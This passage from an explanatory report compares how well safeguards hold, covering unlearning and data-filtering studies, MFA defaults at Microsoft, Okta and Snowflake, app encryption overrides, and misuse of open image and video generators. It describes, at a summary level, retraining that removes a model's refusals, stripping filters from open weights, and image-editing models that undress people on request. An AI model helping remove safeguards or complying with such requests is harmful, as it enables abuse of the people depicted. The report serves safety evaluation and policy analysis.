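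*Circuit breaking* scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The researchers tested it alone and combined with simulated interference. Neither version did much harm to general ability, but ordinary training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid both. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made it hard for the model to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Combining the two protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood retraining followed by a prompt that supplied the answer.

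In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared several approaches on smaller models, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their own method filters medical documents out of the training data, then uses some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

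| Safeguard | Retraining needed, 113 million parameters | Retraining needed, 1.03 billion parameters | Extra error on biology questions, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Filtering individual words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

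Suppression lasted about 20 times as long as filtering alone in the larger model, and its advantage grew with model size. It had a negligible effect on general text. The damage was mainly in biology, the subject closest to medicine, where suppression did more harm than document filtering but less than unlearning.

All four safeguards still failed quickly. 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of one short novel, and two million is perhaps 15 or 20 novels, or 0.01% of the larger model's training data.

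Filtering withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' study and 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, but the studies used very different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specialised facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which it can improve at partly by learning the vocabulary and style. Medicine is also a broad subject that appears in many kinds of documents, so a filter leaves more of it behind. Filtering therefore probably lasts longest for narrow, technical knowledge, and neither figure is a safe guide to another subject.

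### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually tested how often the released version of a model refuses, which is little help in predicting what the model could do after people modify it.

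The researchers assumed an attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The retrained model scored higher than human experts, so testing only the released version would have underestimated what the model could be made to do.

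OpenAI ran the test to help decide whether to release the weights. It wanted to know whether gpt-oss would let attackers do more than they could with existing models, and how much capability further training would add. It compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. The two scored about the same on outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In cybersecurity, the retrained model did worse than o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

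In biology, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests an existing one was already close. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk, and the results contributed to its decision to go ahead.

Some shortcuts in the comparison made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. Other limitations may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The biology and security training datasets were fairly small, and an attacker might have got more out of the model with better software around it or by restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

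OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. The researchers saw no effect from this when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. A model can still learn plenty from half a dataset, so the result isn't strong evidence against the much more thorough filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss is that withholding it prevents little harm if an attacker can get nearly the same help from another open-weight model. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the previous developer's release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out, and they recommend also judging absolute risk.

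## Login, encryption and secret-leak settings in deployed software

Login security has a long record of how many companies leave a safeguard switched on, which laboratory tests can't provide. *Multi-factor authentication* (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft has published figures for MFA as an opt-in setting, as a default and as a requirement.

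### Microsoft's business customers

When a company uses Microsoft's email or cloud services, its employees log in through Microsoft, but the company's own administrator decides whether they need multi-factor authentication (MFA). Microsoft reported in late 2023 that only 0.7% of these users logged in with MFA in a given month in 2017, even counting MFA supplied by other companies.

In 2018 Microsoft made MFA free for every customer, including those on trial accounts. A year later only 1.8% used it. Microsoft estimated that universal use would take another 50 years at that rate, but at 1.1 percentage points a year it would take nearly 90.

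Price was evidently not the main obstacle. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020), of Microsoft's identity security team, says that small businesses and individual developers want to get their email or first application running and don't touch the security settings until somebody hacks them.

In 2019 Microsoft therefore began switching on a bundle of settings called "security defaults" for new customer organisations. These settings require everyone in the organisation to register for MFA and block older programs that can't handle it. Microsoft asks for the second proof mostly when someone logs in from a new device or app, and asks administrators more often.

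| Period | Microsoft's policy for business customers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Opt-in | 0.7% of monthly users had MFA |
| From 2018 | Opt-in and free | 1.8% a year later |
| From 2019 | Default-on for new organisations | Over 80% of them kept it; overall use later passed 25% |
| From 2022 | Default-on extended to existing organisations | Over 94% of them kept it; overall use just over 37% by late 2023 |

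Existing customers kept the default more often than new ones, even though they had more old software for it to disrupt. This was because Microsoft chose existing customers who had never changed their security settings. They were often small and simple organisations, and they were careless about security settings, so they left the new one alone too.

Organisations that switch the default off may still use MFA. By January 2020 Microsoft had enabled security defaults for more than 60,000 new organisations, and only a few hundred had opted out. Weinert says most of those did so to use Conditional Access, a more flexible tool that lets administrators set rules for who needs MFA and when.

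About 2% of users had MFA when organisations had to switch it on, while over 80% of new organisations kept it when Microsoft switched it on for them. This suggests that a default can matter far more than the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found. Nothing else Microsoft tried raised MFA use nearly as much. The 78-point gap is only a rough guide, because it compares a share of users with a share of organisations, and because new organisations have less old software to worry about than the customers behind the 2% figure.

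Overall MFA use rose more slowly, and the default was only one of the causes. Microsoft partly credits changes in work during the pandemic for the rise to 25%. In late 2023, security defaults accounted for more than half of all MFA use, or at least 18.5 of the 37 percentage points. Organisations that had arranged MFA some other way therefore accounted for up to 18.5 points, which could be around ten times the 1.8% of a few years earlier. Some of the organisations on the default would probably have adopted MFA without it.

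Part of the growth may also come from a change in how Microsoft counted MFA use. In January 2020, when the default had reached few organisations, Weinert put the share of business users who had ever used MFA at about 9% by the most optimistic measure, five times the earlier monthly figure. If Microsoft counted more broadly in 2023 than in 2017, the true rise was smaller than the reported one.

### Accounts where MFA is compulsory

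Microsoft sets the login rules itself for consumer services such as Outlook.com and Xbox, and in 2013 it began requiring users to register a second factor, such as a phone number or another email address. Users have 60 days to do so. After that, Microsoft blocks the account until they register one, so every active account older than 60 days has a second factor.

Several teams at Microsoft feared that users would hate the rule. The company reports that hacking of these accounts fell by more than 80% and that customer retention rose by more than 5%. Weinert, who measured from 2014 to 2019, reports that the rate of compromise fell sixfold and retention rose by more than 10%. Both are before-and-after comparisons, and Microsoft was improving other defences at the time, for example by making people change passwords that it had found criminals had obtained. The rule can't account for the whole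 fall in hacking, but it doesn't seem to have driven many people away.

One reason may be that the second factor also helps the user. Before the rule, only 16% of people who forgot their password recovered their account. With a phone number or second address on file, more than 90% recovered it without help. Few other safeguards help their users in this way, and AI content filters don't.

Microsoft has since moved its business customers towards a requirement too. In November 2025 it described MFA as mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud service, so the 37% figure is almost certainly out of date. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 99.97%, but it covers users and devices inside Microsoft, so it does not continue the earlier series.

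In January 2025, 70% of workforce users at customers of Okta, a company that sells login services, had MFA (Liu, 2025, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*). These customers chose a specialised login product, so they probably care more about security than Microsoft's average customer does.

### Testing the claim of 80% fewer compromises

In the year to late 2023, Microsoft switched on security defaults for almost seven million organisations. It says these organisations suffer 80% fewer compromises than those without the defaults. The figure comes from Microsoft's internal data, and the two groups differ in several ways unrelated to the setting.

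Size is probably the most important difference. Microsoft doesn't say whether it counted compromises per organisation or per user. If it counted per organisation, a firm with ten employees would have 80% fewer compromises than a firm with fifty, even if neither had any protection. Many of the organisations with the default were also new, so their employees had had less time to lose their passwords.

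Some organisations without security defaults require MFA through Conditional Access, which makes the comparison group safer and the default look less effective than it is. Others have switched the defaults off because they depend on old software that can't handle MFA, and these organisations are especially exposed. The net effect of these differences is unclear, though the difference in size probably makes the default look more effective than it is.

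Even a fair comparison would measure the combined effect of all the settings. Weinert links blocking older programs to a 67% lower risk of compromise. Attackers rely on those programs for *password spraying*, in which they try a few common passwords on many accounts.

Microsoft could get a much better estimate from its gradual rollout to existing customers. If it chose at random which organisations got the default first, it could compare their break-ins with those at organisations still waiting. It would need to count organisations that later turned the setting off as part of the first group, because their break-ins are part of the default's result. Without random selection, Microsoft could at least compare organisations of similar size and age that got the default early with those that got it late.

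### Why another Microsoft study found 99.22%

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) compared individual business accounts with and without MFA and estimated that MFA lowers the risk of compromise by 99.22%. All of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which cites the study in the same post that contains the 80% claim.

No provider can investigate every account, so the researchers used a method epidemiologists use to correct for under-reporting. Microsoft's specialists had reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed that 1,525 accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it were compromised. The researchers then drew random samples of accounts to estimate what fraction of all compromises the specialists had found, which was roughly 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for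 those without. Dividing the confirmed cases by these fractions gives the estimated totals.

| | Confirmed compromises | Estimated total | Share of accounts compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

MFA reduces the risk of compromise by an estimated 99.22%, but this figure depends heavily on the correction for missed cases. The specialists confirmed ten times as many compromises without MFA as with it, and the correction raises this ratio to about 120. Without the correction, the estimated reduction would be about 91%. Some correction is clearly necessary, but an error in either fraction would change the estimate.

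The table's totals and percentages also imply that slightly more than half of the accounts had MFA in 2022, whereas Microsoft put use at just over 37% a year later. Meyer and colleagues probably counted accounts with MFA set up, while Microsoft counted people who used it.

The accounts differ in other ways too, since an administrator who requires MFA is likely to be careful about other things. A second test in the study largely avoids this problem. It covered past attacks on 7,861 accounts with MFA, in which the attacker had definitely tried to use a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and approval requests in Microsoft's own app in 0.97%. These attackers already had the right password, so most of them would probably have got in without MFA.

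The 99.22% is an estimate of how well MFA protects an account that has it. The 80% comes from comparing organisations that have the default with those that don't, and both groups include users with and without MFA. Suppose MFA stops 99% of break-ins, and 85% of users have it in organisations with the default, compared with 20% in the rest. For every 100 break-ins that would happen if nobody had MFA, organisations with the default would have about 16 and the others about 80. That is 80% fewer, so both of Microsoft's numbers could be correct.

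Neither number measures the default's effect on break-ins across all of Microsoft's business customers. If half of the 37% who used MFA had it only because of the default, the default prevented about a fifth of the break-ins that would otherwise have happened. This estimate assumes that attackers try every account equally often. If they concentrate on unprotected accounts, the benefit is smaller.

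Attackers have also found ways around MFA. In an *MFA fatigue* attack, someone who has stolen a password sends repeated approval requests until the account's owner taps "yes" to make them stop. Microsoft responded with number matching, which requires the owner to enter a number shown on the login screen. Customers could at first choose whether to use it for these requests, but Microsoft later announced that it would apply to everyone, with no way to opt out. A default that turned on only the older kind of MFA would have become less useful over time.

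### Snowflake left the choice to its customers

Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud, offered multi-factor authentication in early 2024 but didn't require it. Between February and October of that year, hackers used stolen passwords to access the data of at least 165 customers of an American software company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, identifies the company as Snowflake and names Ticketmaster, LendingTree and Neiman Marcus among the targets.

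The hackers threatened to publish the data and collected over $2.5 million in ransoms. The customers lost more than $9.5 million, not counting the losses of their own customers, who numbered at least 100 million.

The hackers logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts with stolen passwords, so they didn't have to break into Snowflake's software. TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) reports what the security company Mandiant found when it investigated the attacks. The passwords came mainly from malware on computers that Snowflake didn't own, and some of that malware was active as early as 2020. At least 79.7% of the accounts the hackers used had login details that had been exposed before. Some customers hadn't changed their passwords for four years, and none of the affected customers required MFA. If MFA worked as well here as it did on the leaked passwords that Meyer and colleagues studied, it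 would have stopped nearly all of these logins.

Most of the victims were larger than a small start-up. Large companies have security departments, but they also have thousands of accounts, and an administrator can easily overlook an old one. Liu finds that larger organisations among Okta's customers tend to have lower rates of MFA use.

The breaches can't show how much more dangerous it was to go without MFA, because the hackers looked for accounts that lacked it. They also don't show that turning MFA on by default at Snowflake would have prevented all of the harm. Mandiant's technology chief expected this group and others to repeat the campaign against customers of other software companies, and some of the hackers would presumably have attacked those customers first if Snowflake accounts had been harder to break into.

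Snowflake tightened its MFA policy in stages. About two months after the breach, it gave administrators the option to require MFA for all their users, according to ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA*. It also began prompting people without MFA to set it up. They could dismiss the prompt, but it came back after three days.

In October 2024 Snowflake made MFA the default for users of newly created customer accounts. This would not have protected the victims of the breach, who already had accounts. Changing a default only for new customers leaves out the customers with the oldest passwords. Microsoft took about three years to extend its own default to existing customers.

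Snowflake originally planned to end all password-only logins by November 2025. According to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, the company later moved the deadline to August 2026 and then to October 2026, and trial accounts and "reader" accounts are exempt. Snowflake made the last change after customers complained that the timetable was too complicated.

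Many of Snowflake's users are programs, which helps explain the delay. A program that updates a sales report every night, for example, has to log in without anybody present to type a code. Snowflake's solution is to require programs to use other login methods, such as cryptographic keys, but each customer has to find its programs and change them.

### How Okta dealt with the exceptions

Okta made a similar change to its Admin Console, the control panel where customers manage their users' logins. The console had always required MFA by default, but administrators could lower the requirement to a single factor, and Okta says many did. In 2024, Okta began removing that option.

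Some administrators didn't know that their Okta rules allowed single-factor logins. Others kept their passwords in a secure vault and changed them after every use, so they thought multi-factor authentication (MFA) was unnecessary. Some already completed MFA with another company's login service before reaching Okta. A few had automated test accounts. Some worried that MFA would disrupt the software connecting Okta to their staff directories.

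Okta found a way to keep MFA in all these cases. It warned the administrators who hadn't noticed their rules and added a feature that recognises MFA completed elsewhere. Customers could store the secret that generates login codes alongside a test account's password, so the test program could produce its own codes. The staff directories turned out not to be affected. Okta finished the change for 99% of the organisations concerned within four months and for the rest within a year.

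Okta is describing its own success, and it doesn't say how many customers complained or left. But its list of reasons is unusually useful because it shows why people chose to weaken a default. Some were careless, some had a technical obstacle, and some thought they already had an equally good safeguard.

### Encryption defaults that app developers override

Administrators choose login settings for their own organisations. Phone makers set defaults for app developers, which is closer to what an AI platform does. Apps exchange data with servers, and if the connection is unencrypted, anyone who controls the Wi-Fi network can read or change the data in transit.

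Android has blocked unencrypted web connections by default since Android 9, according to LAC's *Network Communication Requirements*, but developers can allow them again in several ways. One is a settings file that can also change which security certificates the app trusts. In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues examined 1,335,322 apps from Google's app store and found 99,212 of these files. Of the apps with custom settings, 88.87% had settings less secure than the default.

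The 88.87% is a share of these files, and only about 7% of the apps had one. If each file belongs to one app, about 6.6% of all the apps had used a file to weaken the default, and the other 93% had left the default in place. The 88.87% is high because developers rarely write a settings file unless the default causes them a problem. The 6.6% is a minimum, since a developer can also allow unencrypted connections with a single line elsewhere in the app.

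Developers seem to have opted out of Apple's equivalent, App Transport Security, much more often. *liOS* (2020) found that about 75% of some 4,000 iPhone apps had done so. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Android study covered far more apps and counted only one way of overriding the default.

Apple's default is also stricter than Android's. Android's block accepts any encrypted connection, whereas Apple's default, as *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026) describes it, also requires a recent version of the encryption standard, strong ciphers and *forward secrecy*, which keeps old messages safe if someone later steals the server's key. An app may load adverts, pictures or maps from a dozen servers owned by other companies, and one outdated server among them is enough to make the developer want to turn the default off. This would fit the earlier prediction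 that a stricter default leads more developers to disable it, although two studies of different systems can't establish that link.

An Apple developer can make an exception for one server or switch off the protection for the whole app. An exception for one server leaves most of the default in place. Switching off the protection is quicker, and the app keeps working when an advertising company changes its servers. A count of apps with any exception combines both cases, so it overstates how much protection developers have removed.

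An override also doesn't always lead to an attack. An app that permits unencrypted connections may never make one, particularly if its own server requires encryption. If it does, an attacker must still be able to intercept the traffic, and the traffic must contain something worth stealing. But the problem persists. In *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025), permitting unencrypted traffic was the most common weakness in the shopping apps' network settings.

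*Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* also examined what happens to the default when an app leaves Apple's store, comparing 531 iPhone apps with their versions in unofficial Iranian app stores, which distribute copies outside Apple's control. Only ten of the copies had strictly weaker encryption settings. The people who alter these apps want to get round some of Apple's rules, but most have no reason to touch the encryption. People who break a platform's other rules may still leave a default in place if it doesn't get in their way.

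### GitHub's block on leaked keys

A program often needs a secret key to use a paid service, such as an AI company's API. If a programmer leaves the key in code and uploads it to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, anyone can copy the key and run up charges. Since early 2024, GitHub has by default checked uploads to public projects for text that looks like a known type of key, and blocked the upload if it finds any.

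When GitHub blocks an upload that appears to contain a secret key, the programmer can override the block within seconds but has to choose a reason: the key is a dummy for testing, GitHub mistook something else for a key, or the programmer will fix the problem later. A bypass rate that combines these reasons is hard to interpret. If 90 out of 100 overrides are for dummy keys, they do little harm, but if 90 are made with a promise to fix the problem later, the programmers have probably published 90 working keys.

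Each override applies to one upload, and GitHub checks the next as usual. But an exception to Apple's encryption rules stays in the app until somebody removes it, perhaps years after the outdated server has gone. GitHub's approach suits occasional exceptions but would frustrate developers whose product needed one every few minutes.

### How a content filter differs from a login check

A login check should let in only the account's owner, whether that owner is a bank or a toy maker. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to let strangers in, so Okta could work through its customers' objections one at a time and still end up with MFA everywhere.

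An AI provider couldn't do this with a content filter, because a medical service can't discuss overdoses if the filter blocks every mention of them. The provider has to loosen the filter for that customer or lose them. Between 80% and 94% of organisations kept Microsoft's login default, and that is therefore probably close to the most an AI provider could hope for. Apple's encryption rules may be a better guide to what happens when a default blocks something developers need. About three-quarters of the apps in that study had opted out.

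Where a filter falls between these extremes should depend on the product. The talking bear would seldom trigger a filter for sexual content, so its maker would have no reason to change the setting. An app for writing crime novels would soon trigger a violence filter. Its developer needs a way to relax that one category, because a developer offered only a single on/off switch will turn everything off, as some do with Apple's encryption rules.

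AI developers also have less incentive to keep a content filter that annoys their users than companies have to use MFA. A company that neglects MFA risks losing its own data, and Snowflake's customers paid for some of the damage themselves. When a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, the child is harmed, and the developer may never hear about it. The incentive would be weaker even if the filter worked as well as MFA, and no content filter is known to work that well.

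AI providers could copy the way Microsoft introduced its defaults more easily than they could reproduce its results. When Microsoft extended security defaults to existing customers, it chose those who had never changed their security settings. An AI provider could likewise turn on a filter only for accounts that have never chosen a threshold. This would cover the careless toy maker without overriding the threshold the medical service chose.

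Microsoft began adding MFA rules to business accounts in late 2023 and planned a 90-day trial period in which the system would record what each rule would have done without enforcing it. An AI provider could test a new content filter in the same way and show each developer which answers it would have blocked. The developer of a crime-writing app could then adjust the app's violence setting before the filter blocked any chapters for readers.

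## Image and video generators after their weights were released

Microsoft could extend its login default to existing customers because they still logged in through its servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't update the copies people have downloaded, so users who dislike a safer new version can keep the old one. Stability AI's image generators come close to a natural experiment on this, because the company released several versions of the same model with different safeguards.

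### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which generated nearly photographic pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI did not release the weights, filtered sexual images out of the training data, and checked both prompts and generated pictures. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

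Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 four months later, with open weights. Users could easily remove its content filter, and the company had done little to clean the training data. A month later, new software let people train the model to reproduce a person's face from a handful of photos. Until then, abusers had mostly made fake images of celebrities, but now they could target anyone with a few pictures online.

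For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult images from the training data. SDXL, a later version that makes larger pictures, appears to have reversed this. Kamachee and colleagues compared the three versions by counting their derivatives on Civitai, a popular site for sharing altered image models. Most of these derivatives are *adapters*, small add-on files that enable a model to generate a particular style, object or person's face and work only with a compatible model.

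| Version | Sexual derivatives | Ratio of sexual to other derivatives | Other derivatives (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 2 has about 200 times fewer sexual derivatives than version 1, but much of that drop reflects version 2's general unpopularity rather than data filtering. Dividing each count by its ratio, as in the last column, shows that version 2 also has about 80 times fewer derivatives of every other kind. If people had made sexual derivatives of version 2 in the same proportion as for version 1, there would be about 460 instead of 186. The actual count is about 60% lower than that, compared with a 99.5% drop in the raw counts.

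The filtering may have caused some of the unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user who said that people abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, and another who found it poor at celebrities and artists as well. A small disadvantage could also have grown, since people who make adapters have a reason to choose the version that most users already have. The filtering accounts for the whole 200-fold drop if the missing adult images explain all of version 2's unpopularity, and for only the 60% if they explain none of it.

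Even the 60% may be too generous, because the images posted on Civitai became more sexual over time. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed more than 40 million images from the site and found that the share rated as adult rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. If most of version 2's derivatives date from its first few months, before users gave up on it, they were made when sexual material was less common across the site. The same trend could explain part of SDXL's high ratio.

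A company that loses nearly all of its hobbyist users after filtering its training data has a commercial reason not to filter again. SDXL has about 100 times as many sexual derivatives as Stable Diffusion 2 and 30 times as many non-sexual ones. SDXL's better picture quality would have attracted users anyway, so it is unclear from this comparison how many came back for the sexual content.

Version 2 probably did little to reduce the total number of sexual images, because version 1 was still available. Among the 30 most downloaded adapters that Wagner and Cetinic list for January 2025, at least 22 work with version 1.5, and none is labeled for version 2. In the formula, displacement (*s*) was close to 1 for people who wanted sexual images. Stability AI's releases are therefore evidence only about adding a safeguard while the developer's older, unprotected model remains available. Filtering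 version 1 might have had a different effect, because no comparable open-weight model existed then to fall back on.

### What a count of sexual models measures

The harm at issue is the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues instead counted sexual content in general, because searching for the abusive material carries legal and ethical risks. They assume that the two rise and fall together. This is reasonable but loose, because only about 15% of the adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data imitated a real person, while almost a third of all models were tagged "anime".

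Civitai's adult ratings are also imprecise. The lowest one covers both partial nudity and graphic violence. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) compared the site's ratings of several thousand posts with those from OpenAI's moderation service. The two agreed on 77% of the posts, and when they disagreed, Civitai's rating was usually stricter.

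A count of files is also a poor measure of how often people use them. One adapter for SDXL, whose name refers to making clothed people appear naked, had 363,060 downloads by January 2025. It counts as one model, just like an adapter that nobody has downloaded. Pictures that people make on their own computers and never post don't appear in any count.

If these errors affect every version about equally, they matter less for comparing versions than for estimating the amount of abuse. But they may affect some versions more than others. Some popular models specialise in cartoon characters, and the version those models are built on will seem more involved in abuse than it is.

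### Ten open-weight video generators

Video generators reached a similar level of realism in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues chose ten open-weight families, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the previous month. They searched for each family's name on six Reddit forums (three for ordinary AI art and three for adult material), among the models and videos on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each family's share of the adult results by its share of the other results, so a ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in adult material than elsewhere.

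| Family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues describe all four of these families as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but much weaker for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, which each exceed 1 on only one of the three measures.

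Wan accounts for 94% of the adult videos on Civitai and 91% of the others, so its share of adult videos mainly reflects its overall popularity. The model counts are better evidence that people prefer Wan for sexual content in particular, since it accounts for 62% of the adult results and 41% of the rest.

Some of the low ratios may be due to the search terms. Two of the families are called Cosmos and Mochi, and a search for "cosmos" on an AI art forum will presumably also find many pictures of outer space. Those would inflate Cosmos's share of ordinary posts and make it look less used for sexual content than it is.

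The developers of these ten families publish very little about safeguards. Four of their technical reports mention filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph. Only the Cosmos report describes safeguards added after the main training, and only the CogVideoX report mentions testing for sexual content. None of the reports mentions a staged release, in which a developer first offers the model through an API to see how people misuse it. None mentions testing the model after someone has fine-tuned it to produce sexual content, although much of the misuse involves models fine-tuned this way.

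Some developers may have done more than they reported. Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English, and several companies are based outside English-speaking countries. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, but only the CogVideoX team replied, saying briefly that it had done some filtering and testing.

Wan is an awkward case for advocates of data filtering, because Alibaba says it scored all of the training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate. Alibaba hasn't published enough detail to show whether the filter was weak or users found it easy to put the missing material back. The laboratory tests described earlier suggest that filtering works best for narrow technical facts, and knowledge of what a naked body looks like is broader than that.

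### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

A model-hosting site can still control at least its own listings after a model is released. Before 2025, Civitai let users share adapters that imitated real people but prohibited explicit images of them. This rule was hard to enforce because Civitai couldn't control how people used an adapter after downloading it. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters of real people in January 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found a similar number, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times.

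Payment companies forced Civitai to restrict content that depicted real people. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site first stopped people from earning money with such content and made it harder to find. In May 2025 it banned models of real people altogether, citing new laws as well as the payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would seriously hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

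Civitai gave uploaders short notice, and users organised to save what they could. By July they had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The copies had uninformative names such as "Test model", so users couldn't find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name and needed a separate index that the archivists had built.

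Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, and about a tenth of them had reappeared on Hugging Face. That fraction isn't an estimate of *s*. Archivists probably saved the most popular models first, in which case that tenth could account for most of the use. Other copies were on people's own computers or on sites that the reporter didn't search. But a casual user who had relied on Civitai's search box might never have heard of the index.

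Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent but does not explicitly ban models that imitate real people. The company didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still there more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Identical copies are easy to recognise, however. Civitai gives every model a digital fingerprint, and 404 Media's reporter found the copies using a list of deleted models and their fingerprints. Hugging Face could presumably have used the same list to block re-uploads automatically, though it would have missed any altered file.

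*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied sexual image models that users of 4chan, an anonymous forum, had shared. Almost all of the links led to a single public archive. Of the models shared through it, 63% had been deleted at least once by Hugging Face or Civitai, but people could still download them. The researchers conclude that sites should concentrate on stopping such models before publication. The sample couldn't include models that disappeared completely after deletion, so the 63% doesn't show that deletion usually fails.

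In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analyzed 282,154 comments from a 4chan community that makes these images to see whether resource sharing had moved there from Civitai. Mentions of models, adapters and similar resources rose in July and August 2025, soon after Civitai's ban, and then fell back. The researchers suggest that some of the sharing had moved, but their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare these months with the period before it.

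### Editing tools without a filter

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small programs that let anyone run a model in a web browser. The person who builds a Space is a downstream developer and decides whether to include a filter.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or photo. Most of those that checked their output used the filter that Stability AI had supplied with Stable Diffusion. The 3% is close to the 2% that the earlier worked example made up for careless developers with an opt-in filter, but some of the developers in the study left the filter out on purpose.

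A missing filter matters because some image-editing models will undress people on request. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face with an AI-generated photo of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven complied. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

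To measure demand, Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 60% of all requests) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photo, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure. These requests are much more direct evidence of attempted abuse than a count of models, although the researchers couldn't tell how many of the photos showed real people.

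The researchers consider the 73% a minimum because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. But the figure could also overstate how common such requests normally are. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and the researchers recorded no identities, so a few persistent people could account for many of the requests. The percentage may also be high because people who want sexual pictures move to tools that allow them when the big chatbots refuse, while people who want to remove a background can use any tool.

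Two days after news of the study broke, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face what review it carried out before such a tool became public. In June 2026, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the European Parliament approved a ban, due to take effect on 2 December, on AI systems that are designed to make nonconsensual intimate images or lack reasonable safeguards against making them. Under such a ban, a developer whose Space can undress people could no longer treat a filter as purely optional.

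### Whether one unprotected release makes other safeguards pointless

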